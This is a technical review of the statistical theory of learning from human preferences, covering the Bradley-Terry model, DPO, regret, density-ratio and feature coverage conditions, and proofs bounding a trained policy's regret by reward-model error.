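# Data conditions under which learning from human preferences guarantees low policy regret

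## How a policy is trained from human comparisons and how its regret is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's comparisons of its responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any response, and further training shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2, on tasks such as summarising articles and continuing a text in a positive tone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, extended it to general instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the InstructGPT procedure as the standard one.

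A reward model can accurately predict the comparisons in its training set and still lead to a bad language model. The comparisons sample a tiny part of what a language model can write, and training against the reward model moves the language model towards responses that are rare in that sample. Whether this does damage depends on the data. The theory states the conditions on the data in terms of regret, density ratios and coverage, which all refer to steps of the training pipeline.

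### From prompts to a trained policy

A policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A language model is a policy that, given a prompt $x$, produces the response $y$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. Preference training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a pretrained model fine-tuned on demonstrations of good answers.

Developers first gather prompts from some distribution $\rho$. For InstructGPT these were mostly requests that users had sent to OpenAI's models, and about 33,000 of them went into the reward model's training set. For each prompt, developers then draw two responses from a response distribution $\mu$:

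$$x\sim\rho,\qquad y_1,y_2\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x).$$

Together, $\rho$ and $\mu$ make up the data distribution. Many analyses set $\mu=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, but *The Importance of Online Data*, by Song, Swamy and colleagues, distinguishes $\mu$ from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ because the responses may come from some other model, as is common with public datasets.

Next a labeller says which response is better. The usual assumption about these labels is the Bradley-Terry model, under which every response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$ and the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference in reward alone:

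$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses of equal reward each win half the time, a response whose reward is higher by 0.5 wins 62% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. Labels are therefore noisy by assumption, and they are also noisy in practice. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To get more comparisons from each prompt, the InstructGPT team had labellers rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

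Developers then fit a reward model $\hat r$ by maximum likelihood, meaning that they look for the reward function under which the recorded labels are most probable. With $y_+$ for the preferred response in a pair and $y_-$ for the other,

$$\hat r=\arg\max_{r}\sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big).$$

In the last step they train the policy to score well under $\hat r$ while paying a cost for departing from the reference policy:

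$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ rarely gives. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty, including that it keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. The optimiser is usually a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them and adjusts the policy in small steps.

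Current practice departs from this single pass in ways that matter for the theory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says production systems repeat the cycle with fresh preference data and new reward models. Ziegler and colleagues had already done this in some runs, collecting comparisons from the current policy and retraining the reward model 19 times. They warned that a reward model trained only on the original model's responses faces a large distribution shift once the policy has changed. Other developers collect no comparisons. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of dialogue comparisons, ignores its human labels during this stage, and scores the policy's own responses with a public reward model. The prompts used to train the reward model may then have a different distribution from those used to train the policy.

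Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges the last two steps. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that each reward function has exactly one best policy under the KL penalty, and that one can solve for the reward in terms of that policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute for a language model. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry formula, and what remains is a loss in the policy alone:

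$$-\sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right).$$

Minimising this loss requires neither a separate reward model nor sampling from the policy during training. The policy still defines an implicit reward, which can be wrong on rare responses just as a separate reward model can.

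### What comparisons leave undetermined

The cancellation that makes DPO work reflects a limit on what comparisons can reveal. Take any reward function $r$ and add to it an amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt only. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$\big(r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),$$

so every preference probability stays the same, and so does the likelihood of any dataset. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for three responses predict exactly the same labels as rewards of 101, 100.5 and 100. More data does not help. The scale of the rewards, on the other hand, does show up in the labels: doubling a lead of 0.5 raises the predicted win rate from 62% to 73%.

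The missing constant does not affect which policy is chosen. Adding $c(x)$ changes the expected reward of every policy by the same amount, the average of $c(x)$ over prompts, so the ranking of policies stays the same, with or without the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions that differ by a function of the prompt induce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Practitioners therefore set the constant by convention. For example, the InstructGPT team shifted the reward model so that the labellers' demonstrations scored zero on average.

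The constant matters when measuring a reward model's error. Song and colleagues point out that a Bradley-Terry fit can at best make the average of $\big(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)-c(x)\big)^2$ small for some $c(x)$. The constant also matters for algorithms that use the absolute level of reward. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts the fitted reward according to the highest value any policy could reach under it. Adding a constant would change that value without changing how responses to the same prompt compare, so the method first subtracts the value of a fixed comparison policy.

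### A prompt with three responses

An example with one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C, illustrates the remaining definitions. The constant is set so that the learned reward equals the true reward on A and B.

| Response | True reward | Probability in the data | Learned reward | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.001 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

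The reference policy produced the data, so it gives the three responses the same probabilities as the data distribution. The mean absolute error of the learned reward on the data is $0.001\times1.1=0.0011$. The learned reward would also do well on a ranking test, since it correctly orders 99.6% of pairs of different responses drawn from this distribution.

An error of this kind can arise by ordinary chance. In 1,000 comparisons, about two would include C. If one compares C with A and the other compares C with B, labellers who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly would choose C both times with probability $0.27\times0.38$, or about one in ten.

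### Regret and regularised regret

Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of a policy, averaged over prompts and over the policy's responses. The regret of the trained policy is its distance from the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\hat\pi)=J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi),\qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big].$$

This definition does not use the learned reward. In the example, the best policy always gives A. A policy that always gives B has regret 0.5, one that always gives C has regret 1, and the reference policy, whose expected reward is 0.7495, has regret 0.2505. Some papers, including *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), let $\pi^*$ be any policy chosen for comparison. This makes it possible to ask whether training at least matches the best policy that the data describe well.

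Other results concern regularised regret, where the KL penalty counts as part of the goal:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=J(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{Regret}_\beta(\hat\pi)=\max_\pi J_\beta(\pi)-J_\beta(\hat\pi).$$

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure, with $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$. The two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. In the example with $\beta=1$, always giving A has no ordinary regret but earns only $1-\log 2\approx0.31$ after the penalty, while staying at the reference policy earns 0.75. A bound on regularised regret shows that training came close to the best compromise between reward and staying near the reference policy. For large $\beta$, that compromise may itself have substantial ordinary regret.

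### Density ratios and coverage

The density ratio of a response is its probability under a policy divided by its probability in the data, $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$. Its importance comes from a one-line identity. If prompts have the same distribution in both cases, then for any error function $e(x,y)$ that is zero wherever the data have no responses, or for any policy that stays on responses the data can contain,

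$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,e(x,y)\right].$$

The mean error under a policy is the error on the data, reweighted by the density ratio. For a policy that always gives C, this ratio is 1,000 on C, so the mean error rises from 0.0011 on the data to 1.1 under the policy.

Coverage conditions bound this reweighting, and they differ in which policies the bound must hold for. All-policy coverage requires a single bound that holds for every policy training could return. In the example, if training could return any policy, the smallest such bound is 1,000. For language models, it would be far larger. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens, so at least one has a probability of $10^{-470}$ or less in the data. A policy that always gave that sequence would have a density ratio of at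 least $10^{470}$. All-policy coverage is therefore plausible only if something restricts the set of policies.

KL-ball coverage, which Song and colleagues use, restricts it to policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. Always giving A lies at a divergence of 0.69 in the example and always giving C at 6.9. Within a divergence of 1, a policy can give C at most about 22% of the time, so the bound falls from 1,000 to about 221. Single-policy coverage asks for much less: a bound for one good policy, typically the best one. Always giving A has a largest density ratio of 2. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, define both the all-policy and the single-policy version by the largest ratio over all prompts and responses. ("Concentrability" is the older name for coverage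 in this literature.)

Huang and colleagues average the density ratio over the policy's own responses, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$, instead of taking its maximum. Rare responses with high ratios then count for less. For example, a policy that gives A 99% of the time and C 1% of the time has a largest ratio of 10 but an average ratio of only about 2.06. The average equals one plus the chi-square divergence, another standard distance between distributions. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses the square root of this average as its coverage coefficient and splits it into separate parts for changes in prompts and in responses, which is useful for cases like *Rufus-Air*.

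All of these definitions treat each response as unrelated to the others. Feature coverage drops that assumption. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. A comparison then carries information about $\theta$ only along the difference between the two feature vectors, and Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, collect these differences over $n$ pairs in the matrix

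$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\phi(x_i,y_{i,1})-\phi(x_i,y_{i,2})\big)\big(\phi(x_i,y_{i,1})-\phi(x_i,y_{i,2})\big)^\top.$$

Feature coverage requires that the pairs vary in every direction of feature space that matters for reward. The reward of a rare response may then still be learned from comparisons of other responses. If A, B and C had a single feature with values 1, 0.5 and 0, comparisons of A with B would determine $\theta$ and therefore the reward of C, even though the density ratio of C would still be 1,000. The learned reward in the table could not arise with this single feature, because no single weight produces it. This approach assumes that the features are the right ones.

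### Three questions about a reward model and its policy

Much confusion about reward models comes from conflating three questions. The first is whether the reward model's average error is small on responses drawn from the data distribution $\mu$. The second is whether its average error is small on responses drawn from the trained policy $\hat\pi$. The third is whether $\hat\pi$ has low regret.

Coverage connects accuracy on the data to accuracy under the policy, through the reweighting identity. But a policy can still have high regret when the reward model is accurate on the responses it gives. For example, a different reward model might be right about B and C but give A only 0.2. It would have no error on a policy that always gives B, but that policy would still have regret 0.5 because the reward model undervalued A, the response the policy should have moved to. A reward model can also be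 badly wrong about A and still lead to the best policy, for example by giving A a score of 10.

Experiments on language models show the same separation. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites several studies in which a reward model's ranking accuracy correlates poorly with the language model's performance after RLHF. It argues that accuracy treats all ranking mistakes as equally harmful, although some do not harm training. *R-Align* (2026) reports two controlled runs that trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with different reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar scores on standard reward-model benchmarks. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. On general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, the policy kept improving under Qwen3-14B but collapsed under RRM-32B. A fall in true quality while the learned reward keeps rising is called overoptimisation.

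These runs do not establish that poor coverage was the cause, since the benchmark pairs come from yet another distribution and the two reward models differ in many ways. *RewardBench 2* (2025) comes closer to identifying a cause. In its PPO runs, policies did markedly worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from the prompts used for PPO. A coverage coefficient can express this shift in $\rho$. Policies did even worse when the reward model started from a different base model than the policy, which is harder to express with density ratios.

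## Proofs that low error on fully covering data gives low regret

If the data cover every policy that training could return, a reward model that is accurate on the data leads to a policy with low regret. The proof takes four lines, and the proofs of many other guarantees in this literature are variations on it. The second line assumes that training maximises the learned reward, and the fourth assumes that the data cover every policy, either of which can be false.

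### From reward error to regret

Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for the expected learned reward of a policy, $e(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)$ for the reward model's error, and $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ for a bound on the density ratio that holds for every policy. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)
&=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\\
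&\le\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\\
&\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}|e|+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}|e|\\
&\le 2\,C_{\mathrm{all}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}|e|.
\end{aligned}
$$

The equality adds and subtracts the learned reward of both policies. Because $\hat\pi$ maximises the learned reward, $\pi^*$ cannot score higher on it, so the middle bracket is at most zero and can be dropped. This leaves the reward model's error on the best policy and on the trained one. The last step uses the reweighting identity to bound the average error under each policy by the largest density ratio times the average error on the data.

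If the optimiser falls short of the maximum, the bound increases by the shortfall. If training includes the KL penalty, the same proof works with the penalised objective $J_\beta$ in place of $J$. The penalty does not depend on the reward function, so it cancels inside the two remaining brackets, and the result bounds regularised regret.

In the three-response example, the mean absolute error on the data is 0.0011 and the largest density ratio is 1,000, so the bound is $2\times1{,}000\times0.0011=2.2$. This is uninformative, because no policy in the example has regret above 1. The bound is loose mostly because it allows an error of 1.1 for the best policy, which always gives A and has no reward error. The 1.1 it allows for the trained policy is exact, because maximising the learned reward leads to always giving C, where the error is 1.1. The dropped bracket was $1-1.1=-0.1$, and including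 it gives the true regret of $0+1.1-0.1=1$. To guarantee regret of at most 0.1 with this bound, the error on the data would have to be at most 0.00005.

The proof uses the density ratio for only two policies. The condition requires a bound for every policy because we don't know in advance which one training will return, and training favors responses that the reward model overrates. If training could return any policy, the bound would be enormous for a language model, as the count of 100-token sequences showed.

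### The same bound for reward differences

The bound above is not useful in this form for a reward model fitted to comparisons, because its error term includes the undetermined constant $c(x)$. A reward model that was too high by exactly 100 everywhere would have a mean absolute error of 100 and still produce the right policy.

The repair is to pair the two policies. Both answer the same prompts, so one can draw $y_1$ from $\pi^*$ and $y_2$ from $\hat\pi$ and combine the two remaining brackets into one expectation:

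$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y_1\sim\pi^*,\;y_2\sim\hat\pi}\Big[\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big)-\big(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big)\Big].$$

The quantity inside is the error in a predicted reward difference, and any $c(x)$ cancels from it. Song and colleagues derive this inequality for the penalised objective and then move from the two policies to the data. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error in reward differences when both responses come from $\mu$. An average is at most the root of the average square, and the density ratio of a pair is the product of two density ratios, so it is at most $C_{\mathrm{all}}^2$. Hence

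$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{all}}^2\,\varepsilon}=C_{\mathrm{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

In the example, a pair drawn from the data contains C exactly once with probability 0.002, and the squared error on such a pair is 1.21. This makes $\varepsilon\approx0.0024$ and the bound about 49. This bound is even looser than the bound of 2.2 because it allows for the worst density ratio in both halves of the pair at once.

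### Replacing the largest ratio by the average

The largest density ratio can come from a response that the policy almost never gives. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the root mean squares of its factors, avoids this. Write $w=\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[w\,|e|\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]}=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]}.$$

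The last step holds because weighting by $w$ under $\mu$ is the same as averaging under $\pi$. The multiplier is now the square root of the average density ratio over the policy's own responses. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* proves this inequality and applies it to the gap between the learned and true value of one policy. Bounding regret requires applying it twice, to $\pi^*$ and to $\hat\pi$.

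It also carries over to reward differences. One may subtract from the learned reward its average error on each prompt, which changes no policy's rank. The mean squared error that is left equals $\varepsilon/2$, since the squared difference of two independent draws is on average twice the variance. Therefore

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[w^*]}+\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat w]}\Big)\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,C_{\mathrm{all}}\,\varepsilon},$$

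where $w^*$ and $\hat w$ are the density ratios of the two policies. Even with the worst case for both policies, the result grows with the root of $C_{\mathrm{all}}$, where the bound for pairs grew with $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ itself. With $C_{\mathrm{all}}=1{,}000$, a guarantee of regret below 0.1 requires $\varepsilon$ below $10^{-8}$ in one case and below $5\times10^{-6}$ in the other.

| Bound in the three-response example (true regret 1) | Calculation | Value |
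|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio, mean absolute error | $2\times1{,}000\times0.0011$ | 2.2 |
| Largest ratio, squared error on pairs | $1{,}000\times\sqrt{0.0024}$ | 49 |
| Average ratio for each policy | $(\sqrt2+\sqrt{1{,}000})\times\sqrt{0.0012}$ | 1.15 |

The average ratio does not always give the tighter bound. For the earlier policy that gives A 99% of the time and C 1% of the time (largest ratio 10, average 2.06), the true mean error is 0.011. The largest ratio gives a bound of exactly that, $10\times0.0011$, while the average ratio gives 0.05, because squaring puts more weight on the one large error. If the reward model were instead off by 0.1 on every response, the largest ratio would give 1 and the average ratio 0.14. So the average ratio gives a tighter bound when errors are spread out, but can give a looser one when a few rare responses account for all the error.

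### DPO, and how many comparisons it takes

The argument also applies to DPO. Its policy is by construction the best one under the KL penalty for its own implicit reward, so the middle bracket is again at most zero. Song and colleagues assume that the data come from the reference policy and that this implicit reward has mean squared error at most $\varepsilon$ on its responses. Their Theorem 4.1 then gives

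$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),$$

where $\pi^*_\beta$ is the best policy for the penalised objective. They note that accuracy on reward differences is enough. They also prove that DPO can fail without all-policy coverage, which the next section takes up.

This bound is on regularised regret. Ordinary regret can be larger by at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the penalty on the best unpenalised policy. If that policy always gives A and $\beta=0.1$, the difference is at most 0.07. A tiny $\beta$ would make this term negligible, but it causes a problem for DPO. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024), which compares the two methods for linear rewards and policies of a matching form, finds that DPO's bounds depend so heavily on $\beta$ that it can be neither arbitrarily small nor arbitrarily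 large.

The theorem takes a small $\varepsilon$ as given. To get one from data, Song and colleagues cite a standard result for a reward model fitted by maximum likelihood to $N$ comparisons. If developers choose it from a finite class $\mathcal R$ of reward functions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{c\,\kappa^2\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}$$

for a constant $c$. The class has to contain the true reward, up to a constant per prompt, or some error will remain at any $N$. Since regret depends on $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the bound on regret falls as $1/\sqrt N$: four times as many comparisons halve it.

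The factor $\kappa$ measures how far the link between rewards and labels is from a straight line, and it can be large. A response whose reward is 5 higher than the other's wins 99.3% of comparisons, and one whose reward is 6 higher wins 99.8%. Labels therefore carry little information about the size of a large reward gap, so bounds that must allow for large gaps are looser. In Zhu and colleagues' bound for linear rewards, the corresponding constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

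### Prompt shift

So far the prompts have had the same distribution in the comparisons as in policy training. In practice they often differ. Let $\rho_{\mathrm{label}}$ be the distribution of the labelled prompts and $\rho$ that of the prompts on which the policy trains and runs. The density ratio of a prompt and response together is then a product:

$$\frac{\rho(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho_{\mathrm{label}}(x)\,\mu(y\mid x)}=\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\mathrm{label}}(x)}\times\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

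All the bounds above hold with this ratio in place of the ratio for responses alone. The constant $c(x)$ still cancels, since both policies answer the same prompts.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* separates the two causes in the Cauchy-Schwarz version. Its coverage coefficient, the root of the average joint ratio, is at most a prompt factor times a response factor:

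$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\mathrm{label}}}\Big[\Big(\tfrac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\mathrm{label}}(x)}\Big)^2\Big]}\;\times\;\sup_x\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\Big(\tfrac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\Big)^2\,\Big|\,x\Big]}.$$

Suppose 10% of the labelled prompts are about programming but 50% of the prompts in policy training are. The prompt ratio is 5 for programming and 0.56 for everything else, and the prompt factor is 1.67. If every prompt had the example's three responses, a policy that always gives C would have a response factor of $\sqrt{1{,}000}\approx31.6$, and the product would be about 53. The largest joint ratio would be 5,000. A moderate change in the mix of prompts therefore increases the bound far less than a move to responses the data hardly contain. But if a kind of prompt has no comparisons at all, its ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

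The factorisation helps decide what data to collect. More comparisons of the same sort reduce the error on the data without changing either factor. New prompts reduce the prompt factor, and responses sampled from a more recent policy reduce the response factor. The paper concludes that preference data can help by lowering either the error or the coverage coefficient, but it derives no rule for dividing a labelling budget between them. It also bounds the error from estimating a policy's score from $n$ prompts with $K$ sampled responses each, which the four-line proof ignores. This error is of order $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt{nK}$, so extra responses per prompt cannot make up for too few prompts.

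### Feature coverage

When the reward is linear in known features, $r^*(x,y)=\theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y)$, the only unknown is the $d$-dimensional vector $\theta^*$, so comparing two responses also gives information about many others. Zhu and colleagues have in mind the features produced by a pretrained language model with its last layer removed.

With this assumption, the bound for reward differences becomes an inner product. Let $u$ be the average difference between the features of a response from $\pi^*$ and one from $\hat\pi$, and let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of feature differences over the compared pairs defined in the previous section. When $\Sigma$ is invertible, another use of Cauchy-Schwarz gives

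$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le(\theta^*-\hat\theta)^\top u\le\underbrace{\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}}_{\text{error on the data}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}}_{\text{coverage}}.$$

The error factor is the root-mean-square error in predicted reward differences on the pairs in the dataset. Zhu and colleagues show that for the maximum-likelihood fit it is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

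$$\frac1\gamma\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $1/\gamma$ is the constant that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. They argue that no method can improve on the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate. The same rate holds when labellers rank several responses and developers split each ranking into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, with $n$ then counting rankings.

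The coverage factor has the same role as the density ratio. It is large when the two policies differ in a direction of feature space along which the compared pairs hardly vary. If the pairs vary substantially in every direction, the factor is moderate for all policies, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that maximising the learned reward is enough. If the pairs vary substantially only in the direction of one good policy, training also needs pessimism, which a later section discusses.

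#### The connected-graph condition

If responses share no features, so that each has its own coordinate and its own unknown reward, then for a single prompt $\Sigma$ is the Laplacian matrix of a graph. The graph has a point for each response and a line between any two responses that a labeller has compared. Zhu and colleagues observe that the comparisons determine all reward differences if this graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines joins any two points. The rewards themselves are determined only up to a constant, which does not matter.

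Reward differences add up along a path of comparisons. Comparing A with B and B with C gives the difference between A and C, even if no labeller has compared those two. If labellers compare only A and B, C is isolated and its reward could be anything. When responses are unrelated, each prompt needs its own connected graph of comparisons. A dataset with one pair per prompt connects two responses to each prompt and leaves all the others isolated.

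A connected comparison graph guarantees the right answer only in the limit of many comparisons. With a finite number, the reward model can still have a large error between responses that few comparisons link. In the three-response example, about 2 comparisons in 1,000 join C to the other two responses, so the coverage factor for A against C is 22.4 even though the graph is connected. Multiplying this by the root-mean-square error on pairs, 0.049, gives 1.1, which is exactly the reward model's error in A's lead over C.

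#### Responses absent from the data

Shared features add links that the comparisons alone do not provide. If A, B and C have a single feature with values 1, 0.5 and 0, the coverage factor for A against C drops from 22.4 to 2.8 under the same data distribution.

If C were missing from the data, its density ratio would be infinite, but the coverage factor would be only 2. The lead of A over C is twice the lead of A over B, so comparisons of A and B alone estimate it with twice the error. After 1,000 such comparisons, the estimated lead of A over C would have a standard error of about 0.13 around its true value of 1, and the chance of ranking C first would be negligible. When each response had its own reward, two unlucky labels were enough to rank C first.

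The same mechanism can identify a good response that appears in no comparison. In an example by Song and colleagues, three responses have the feature vectors $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, and the data contain only the first two. Let the reward weights be 1 and 10, so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, but its conclusion requires this one.) Comparisons show that the second response's reward is 4.5 higher than the first's, and by linearity the third's must be 4.5 higher than the second's. Starting from equal probabilities, an exact DPO fit with $\beta=1$ gives the unseen third response a probability of 98.9% and lowers the probability of both responses in the data.

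Song and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning on a fitted reward model raised the probability of the best response and lowered the probability of responses that had won comparisons. In a second simulation, 500 responses had no shared features and the data covered half of them. DPO again raised the probability of unseen responses, although the data gave no information about their quality. Together, the simulations suggest that a rise in the probability of unseen responses does not by itself show whether training succeeded.

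It matters that coverage refers to feature differences rather than features. Song and colleagues state their condition in terms of features, and the two vectors in their data, $(1,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, span the plane. But comparing them reveals only the difference between the two weights. That is enough for a third response at $(0,1)$. It would not be enough for a third response at $(1,1)$, although the condition on features would still hold, because that response's lead over the first equals the second weight, which could take any value without changing the predicted labels.

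#### How demanding feature coverage is

Even when the data cover all directions, the bound on regret can grow faster with $d$ than $\sqrt{d/n}$ does. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ measure how much the pairs vary in each of $d$ perpendicular directions. If no feature vector is longer than $L$, they sum to at most $4L^2$, so the smallest is at most $4L^2/d$. For policies that differ in the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, the coverage factor contributes another $\sqrt d$, and the bound is of order $d/\sqrt n$. With 4,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.2 but $d/\sqrt n$ is about 13. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful text lie close to a surface of much lower dimension, which would make the effective $d$ smaller.

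Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that data rarely satisfy full coverage in high dimensions, and replace it with an approximate version. Every feature vector must lie close to the subspace that the training prompts span, and the part outside that subspace must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$, where $n$ is now the number of prompts. They prove that the regularised regret then falls as $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, and describe the result as dimension-free.

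That description needs a qualification, because the constant in the bound contains the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of a feature covariance matrix. By the same argument about eigenvalues, this inverse grows at least in proportion to the number of directions covered, so the bound is at least of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ covered directions. A bigger limitation is that the theorem assumes training on the true reward. It shows how a policy can generalise from some prompts to others, but doesn't account for the error of a reward model learned from comparisons. The result extends to gradient-based training, but to match the $1/\sqrt n$ rate the guarantee needs $n^2$ steps of full gradient ascent or $n^4$ steps of stochastic gradient ascent. With 10,000 prompts, the stochastic version needs $10^{16}$ steps.

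#### The assumption about the reward

Feature coverage lets a developer infer rewards for unseen responses because it assumes that the reward is linear in features known beforehand. Comparisons of covered responses may not reveal when this assumption is false. Suppose A and B have features 1 and 0.5 and rewards 1 and 0.5 as before, but C has feature 0 and a true reward of 2. Comparisons of A with B fit the linear model perfectly and imply a reward of 0 for C. The trained policy always gives A and has regret 1, however many comparisons of A with B the developer collects. The developer could have detected the gap in the data from the density ratio of C, but not from the feature matrix, which indicates full coverage.

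When a linear function can only approximate the reward, the RLHF bound in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* contains an extra term that is proportional to the misfit and does not shrink with more data. DPO can do better if the best penalised policy still has the assumed form even though the reward does not, because a suitable choice of $\beta$ then makes its bound shrink with more data.

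In practice, reward models are neural networks whose features change during training, so the assumptions of linearity and fixed features do not hold exactly. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound includes a term that grows with the curvature of the reward function and does not vanish as $n$ increases. They leave open how to remove this term. The bounds based on density ratios apply to any class of reward functions, linear or not, that contains the true one, but they require the data to contain every response the trained policy might give.

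## Counterexamples where an accurate reward model yields a bad policy

The bounds in the previous section multiply the reward model's error on the data by a coverage factor. Several papers construct small problems in which the error is tiny, but the coverage factor is huge and the policy's actual regret is large. These problems rule out any general guarantee based on accuracy alone.

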